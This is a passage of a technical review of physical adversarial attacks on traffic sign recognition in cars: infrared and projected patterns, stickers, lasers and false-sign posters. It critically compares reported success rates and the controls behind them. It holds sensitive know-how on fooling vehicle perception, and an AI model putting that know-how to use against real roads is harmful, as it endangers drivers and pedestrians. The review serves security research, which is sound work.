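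On a laptop, training VIPA's scene model took about 15 minutes and optimising the pattern took another 30 to 45 minutes. The attacker does this before the encounter, but has to repeat it for every scene and may have to start again if the object moves even slightly.

### Infrared light: seconds, dollars and lux

The near-infrared study tested light that people can't see but some cameras record. It reports time and cost more fully than the other trials. Computing a pattern took about four minutes and up to 2,500 queries for a classifier's scores. The equipment cost less than $50, and deployment took about 50 seconds. The pattern then stayed fixed, so there was no deployment delay for later cars.

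The researchers prepared ten patterns for each of five goals. All the patterns worked indoors, from a standard camera position under about 1,000 lux of ordinary light. The next table shows the outdoor results.

| Goal | Stationary camera | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as the highest limit | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
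| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first column counts patterns, so 80% means eight out of ten patterns. The other two count video frames. The 99.4% is 162 of 163 frames in one video, so the attack was highly consistent within that drive, but this is only one encounter. The rows are also hard to compare. Causing any wrong label should be easier than causing a chosen one, yet the untargeted rate from the moving car is lower than most of the targeted rates, presumably because each goal used different signs and patterns.

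The last row is also relevant to the dispute about stop signs, because patterns designed for a detector hid the sign in about 80% to 86% of frames filmed from a moving car. Physical patterns can therefore make detectors miss a sign, even though the stickers designed for a classifier had not fooled them.

To test the effect of distance and angle, the researchers moved the camera to 17 indoor positions, between 4 and 9 metres along the road and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to the side. Most success rates were above 90%, but one targeted attack fell to 50% at one of the steeper angles and to between 60% and 70% at some longer distances near the roadside. An average over all positions would have hidden these lower rates.

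As a control, the researchers checked that the infrared light alone, without a pattern, didn't change the label. They didn't repeat the physical trial with random patterns, though. In their digital tests, randomly placed patterns fooled a classifier on 45% of images and hid signs from a detector on 67%. Part of the success in the last two rows may therefore come from covering the sign with light and shade, whatever the pattern.

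In simulation, the success rate for getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign fell from 76% at 10 lux to 69% at 2,000 lux and about 1% at 5,000 lux. The physical tests took place at around 1,000 lux, while direct sunlight is usually tens of thousands of lux, so their results are good evidence for dim or shaded conditions but not for a sunny road.

### How the near-infrared study re-ran earlier attacks

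The researchers also compared their attack with two earlier infrared attacks designed to deceive thermal cameras. They adapted the earlier attacks' methods for choosing shapes to their own simulated light and tested all three attacks on the same traffic signs.

| Attack | Digital success rate | Average queries | Deployment time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infrared patches with learned shapes | 74.6% | 200 | about 5 minutes |
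| HotCold Block | 82.6% | 200 | 30 minutes |
| Near-infrared pattern | 95.1% | 68 | about 50 seconds |

Comparing attacks using the same signs and light is much fairer than copying success rates from the original papers. But each row of the table combines a success rate from a simulation with the time needed to deploy a real object, and the study doesn't explain where the times for the rival attacks came from. The success rates are evidence about how well each way of choosing a pattern works, but they don't show how well the rival attacks' original devices work.

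The rivals' average of exactly 200 queries suggests that they always used a fixed number, whereas the near-infrared search could use up to 1,000 and stopped at its first success. The higher limit probably made little difference to its success rate. If the 4.9% of searches that failed each used 1,000 queries, the successful ones needed only about 20 on average, well below 200.

All these rates are for attacks that could query the tested classifier or use its gradients. When the researchers prepared near-infrared patterns on one classifier and tested them digitally on another, the average success rate over 12 pairs was 67%, compared with more than 95% on the classifier used for preparation. They don't describe using a second classifier in the physical trials, so the high rates from the moving car probably don't measure transfer between classifiers.

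### PAPLA: the same attack on a screen, on paper and in projected light

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, directly measured how much less effective attacks are on real objects than in digital images. They used two existing digital attacks, each aimed at a different detector, to design patches for five objects. They added each patch to a photograph, then printed the patch and stuck it on the real object.

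Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 0.97. The digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but the same patches printed on paper lowered it only to 0.90. Printing removed more than three quarters of the effect, even with an industrial printer that cost about $35,000.

These are confidence scores, not success rates. If a detector reports objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, the digital patches hid the object in two of the ten combinations of object and attack, and the printed patches hid it in none. Most of the objects would still have been detected, so the average of 0.66 does not indicate a strong attack.

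The researchers suggest two causes, inaccurate colours and camera noise. On average, 99% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its printed version, and 78% differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. These percentages include even the smallest differences, so they don't show how much either cause contributed.

PAPLA, their alternative, designs the patch on the object itself. A projector displays a patch, a camera photographs it, and the program uses the detector's response to improve the patch before projecting it again. Against the detector YOLOv3, this gave much lower confidence than printed patches:

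| Object | Printed patch | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, higher score of two lenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The last column shows the higher of the confidences from a stereo camera's two lenses. With one lens, confidence falls well below 0.5 for all four objects, but with two, it does so only for the stop sign. Some of PAPLA's success therefore depended on a very exact camera position.

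Besides being learned on the real object, PAPLA's projected patches altered the photographs about four times as much as the printed patches did, by one standard measure. To separate the two effects, a tester could project the digitally designed patches and some random ones at the same brightness. Without those two controls, the experiment shows that PAPLA works better than these printed patches, but not how much of the gain comes from learning on the real object.

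PAPLA receives feedback on every attempt, so its results are an upper bound for one-shot attacks. Its patches also transferred unevenly to other detectors. The patch that completely hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 had no effect on the confidence of three other detectors, but it reduced the newer YOLOv11's confidence by 31%.

Biton and colleagues also made 81 runs with a model car, one for each combination of three projectors, three levels of room light, three distances and three angles. The median reduction in the detector's confidence was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. The attack therefore worked best near the limit of the detector's range, since beyond 1.5 metres the detector didn't find the car even without a patch.

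Outdoors, confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. The final values come from the last step of a process in which confidence rose and fell unpredictably. To measure a proper success rate, the researchers would have to keep the patch fixed and take a new series of photographs.

### Few scenes, many images

The number of images in a physical trial is usually a poor guide to how much evidence it contains:

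| Result | Scenes or drives | Outcomes counted | Models also used in preparation? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues, abstract stickers on LISA-CNN, drive-by | Probably one drive | 33 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, CAPAA on unseen classifiers | 10 objects | 1,120 | No |
| *VIPA*, untargeted | 5 scenes | 900 | Yes |
| Near-infrared study, lowest speed limit at 10 km/h | One drive | 163 | Probably |
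| Biton and colleagues, outdoors | 2 objects | 2 | Yes |

Only CAPAA's test clearly measures transfer to new models, and it used indoor objects, not traffic signs. In every trial, the attack's designers also chose the scenes, and some scenes suit an attack much better than others. For example, VIPA had trouble with dark surfaces and dense foliage, and PAPLA can't follow moving objects. In the near-infrared trial, the researchers drove no faster than 30 km/h for safety. None of the trials tested an attack on a complete recognition system in a commercial vehicle.

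These trials don't support reducing simulated success rates by a fixed amount to estimate real ones. Printing removed most of the effect of Biton and colleagues' patches, but the near-infrared attack succeeded on all 50 photographs of signs under real infrared light, compared with 88% to 94% under simulated light. ELA's outdoor videos don't help with this comparison because it is unclear whether their laser light was real.

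Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Evtimov and colleagues designed their stickers for changing distances and angles, and Feng and colleagues tested each candidate under simulated changes of view and light, but Biton and colleagues used a software library's default settings for their printed patches. A simulated success rate thus predicts physical success better for a pattern optimised for realistic variation than for one fitted to a single photograph. To measure the remaining gap, a tester should run the same finished pattern in simulation and with real objects, using the same camera positions and success rule.

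## Tests on commercial traffic sign recognition

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. Manufacturers don't publish the recognition models or explain how the software turns hundreds of video frames into one displayed sign. An outside tester can therefore measure only what the car displays or does. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that earlier tests of such products covered one car model each, sometimes without naming it.

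### Three attacks on four car models

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They published a list of five models, including one they had not tested, so that readers could not match a weakness to a product. They mostly studied hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from recognising a real sign. They chose three attacks that had already worked in physical tests against machine-learning models they were not designed on: RP₂, the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE.

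The researchers prepared the patterns on two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the altered signs in front of the cars. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign. The attacks were one-shot and static, and the success rate is the share of encounters, not frames, in which the attack succeeded.

The results differed sharply between products. An existing attack worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain cars, which made those products easier to fool than the academic models that researchers usually test. But the success did not extend to other cars or other kinds of sign, and the overall rates were much lower than the original papers had suggested. FTE's reported success against a commercial system, for example, did not generalise. The low overall rate describes an attacker's chances against an unknown car, so it understates the risk to owners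 of vulnerable cars.

### How the cars remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues think that one major reason for the low rates is a feature they call spatial memorization, which they found to be common in these products. It works as follows:

1. The camera detects a sign for at least a short time, t.
2. The software stores the type of sign and its location.
3. If the sign disappears from later frames, the stored sign remains.
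4. The software clears it once the car has finished reacting to it, for instance by driving past.

In one test, a car was shown a stop sign for one second and still had it in memory 60 seconds after the sign was hidden.

The car's memory of signs makes hiding a sign harder, because the car stores the sign if the attack fails even once during the approach. It also makes creating a false sign easier, because the pattern only has to work once, for time t.

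The drives don't show how much of the low success rate is due to memory and how much to patterns that never fooled the car's detector. Starting some drives closer to the sign could separate the two. A pattern that works only at close range should hide the sign more often on those drives, because the car has had no earlier chance to store the sign. If the pattern doesn't fool the detector at any distance, the starting point will make no difference.

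### The same share of frames, different encounters

To include memory in the success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in time t. If the car can read the sign over a distance d and travels at speed v, there are

m = d ÷ (v × t)

segments. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed in only one. Let hⱼ be the chance that the sign stays hidden in segment j, and aⱼ the chance that a false sign registers there. If the segments are independent, the success rates for the whole encounter are

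hiding: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

false sign: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

The second formula is the success rate for any of several attempts, with segments in place of attempts. In every row of the next table, the approach to the sign has two segments of equal length, and the attack succeeds in half of all frames. The first row is an example from Wang, Xie and colleagues.

| Where the attack succeeds | Share of frames | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
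|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never in the first segment, always in the second | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| In each segment with a chance of 50%, independently | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| In both segments of every other drive | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The frame-level rate can be wrong by 50 percentage points in either direction. The researchers found a gap of about that size when they applied their measure to published attacks on academic models. For attacks with full access to the model, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks that relied on transfer reached only about 13%. One improvement in attack design had raised the frame-level rate by more than 20% but raised the system-level rate by just 1%. The researchers calculated these figures from frame-level results and did not run further tests on cars.

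The car's speed also affects the success rate. Suppose a car can read a sign over 50 metres and needs half a second to store it. At 10 metres per second, the approach lasts ten half-second segments. An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each segment must succeed in all ten, which happens in 35% of encounters. At 20 metres per second there are only five segments, and the rate rises to 59%. A false sign with a 10% chance per segment needs to succeed only once, so its rate falls from 65% to 41% at the higher speed. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real segments are not independent: glare or a badly placed pattern can affect all of them.

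### False signs on two production cars

When the study appeared, UC Irvine (2025) announced that cheap stickers could make cars ignore signs or brake for signs that don't exist. It quoted the study's lead author as saying that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". These claims went further than the road tests, which focused on hiding signs and recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they braked.

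*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested false signs directly. The team used an image generator to design posters that detectors take for traffic signs but most people don't. They prepared the posters on surrogates and drove two production cars from different brands past them, ten times per scenario. After each drive they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored on one drive couldn't count as a success on the next.

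The cars displayed the false sign, a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing, on 97% of drives. One failure in 30 or 40 drives would give about that figure, so the true rate for these cars and posters could be as low as the mid-80s. The result is still strong evidence that a static pattern can transfer to a commercial product without any feedback. However, all the drives took place on a sunny afternoon. At night, a public detector recognised the false stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect the attack to still succeed 100% of the time in a car because of memory, but they inferred that figure and did not test it on the road.

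### Displaying a sign and stopping for it

Ma and colleagues also simulated a complete driving system, with ten runs per attack. The car stopped for their false stop sign every time and never for those of three rival attacks, although one of the rivals had fooled public detectors in 45.8% of digital test images. They attribute these failures to the car recognising the rival patterns only when it was too close to react. A brief success may therefore put a false sign on the dashboard without making the car stop.

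Distance matters just as much for attacks that hide a sign from the detector. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then removed detections at the same rates in a simulated car with object tracking, planning and control. The attacks had average frame-level success rates between 5.2% and 71.2%, but none made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. In each case, the car was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

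The 71.2% also shows why a control matters. It is the plain average of the nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest ranges this detector, YOLOv2, never found the sign even without an attack. By the same average, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether a car can stop. Against YOLOv5, the frame-level rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, and at 35 miles per hour the car failed to stop in 100% of runs, up from 0%. The effect of a gain of about 20 points in the frame-level rate can therefore range from almost nothing to a failure to stop in every run, depending on where in the approach the extra frames fall.

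Even the original attacks caused violations in some simulated cars. When the researchers varied the tracking and braking settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations if the car could brake hard, but the violation rate reached 50% if the car braked gently and so had to start earlier. The researchers also removed detections at random, frame by frame. In real video, missed detections tend to come in runs, and a tracker drops a sign after a long run of misses, so the simulation may understate how often the attacks would work.

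Other simulations did find effects on driving. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs delayed automatic braking, and the car passed the sign. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a patch of the redesigned kind on a simulated car that begins to stop once it detects the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h it missed over half, even when the patch's brightness was adjusted most of the way to match its surroundings. With an unaltered sign it always stopped safely. These results don't contradict the 2023 study, because each simulated car had its own rules for confirming and forgetting a sign.

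### Does it help to renew the attack on every frame?

ELA, the laser policy of Sun and colleagues, renews its beam on every frame. It succeeded on 60% of frames of the speed limit 30 sign, against 7% for AdvLB. If a car's approach to the sign had five independent segments with those chances of success, ELA would produce a false sign in at least one segment in 99% of encounters, and AdvLB in 30%. ELA would keep the real sign hidden through all five segments in only 8% of encounters, and AdvLB almost never would. A 60% success rate would therefore be nearly useless for hiding a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has recognized.

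In principle, renewing the attack helps most with hiding a sign, because it can correct a pattern that stops working as the view changes. Renewal helps less with creating a false sign, because a static pattern needs to work at only one distance. It may even make the attack less effective if successive beams produce different wrong labels and none lasts long enough for the car to store it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, designed their attack to produce a stable wrong label. They count an attack as stable only if the classifier returns the same wrong label over enough consecutive frames, since a changing label could trigger a fail-safe. Their flickering lamp tracks the approaching car and adjusts its timing to keep the same stripes on the sign. In the best road test with a camera used in a commercial driving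 platform, the wrong label held for 94% of frames, though the attacker had access to the classifier. The result still shows that an attack can adapt to every frame by keeping one pattern in place, without choosing a new one each time.

Because the car stores the signs it reads, a hiding attack also has to be in place before the car can first store the sign, not just before it passes the sign. ELA needs 0.22 seconds to respond to a new scene, so it could be too late if it starts when the sign becomes readable. A false sign can appear later, as long as the car still has time to store it and react.

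A test of a one-shot attack should report when each success occurred. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, the most informative figure is the longest run of frames in which the model still recognized the sign correctly. If it is meant to produce a false sign, the most informative figure is the longest run of frames with the same wrong label, along with the distance at which that run began. Researchers can calculate these figures from saved frame-by-frame results without another drive.

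### Newer driving systems and changing software

Some newer systems plan the car's path directly from camera images, so there may be no separate sign reading to score. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four such planners using recorded driving data. On one recording, the optimised patch had a success rate of 100% on all four. A control patch with a random texture also had a success rate of 100% on one of them, but didn't change any planner's collision rate. Without this control, the test would not have shown that a change in the plan can count as a success even when it makes no difference to safety.

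Counting whole journeys avoids that problem. In simulation, the attack in *Beyond Crash* diverted the victim's car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. That attack uses feedback, so its success rate isn't comparable with a fixed poster's. *AD²* counts collisions and the red lights and stop signs the car runs, and measures the share of the route it completes.

The tests on real products cover first four car models and later two, all anonymous, so nobody can repeat them on the same models or tell whether the two groups overlap. Because the software is unknown, a failed attack could be due to a robust detector, memory or another source of information, such as a map.

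Updates can also make a result obsolete. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of a driving model that reasons in text before it acts. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of simulated tests on Alpamayo1 and 48% on Alpamayo1.5, while attacks that slow the model down worked better on the newer version. The study doesn't establish that these attacks would work through a real camera, but a software update could similarly change how vulnerable a car's sign recognition is. A success rate for a commercial car therefore needs a date and a software version, which researchers can publish even when they withhold the brand.
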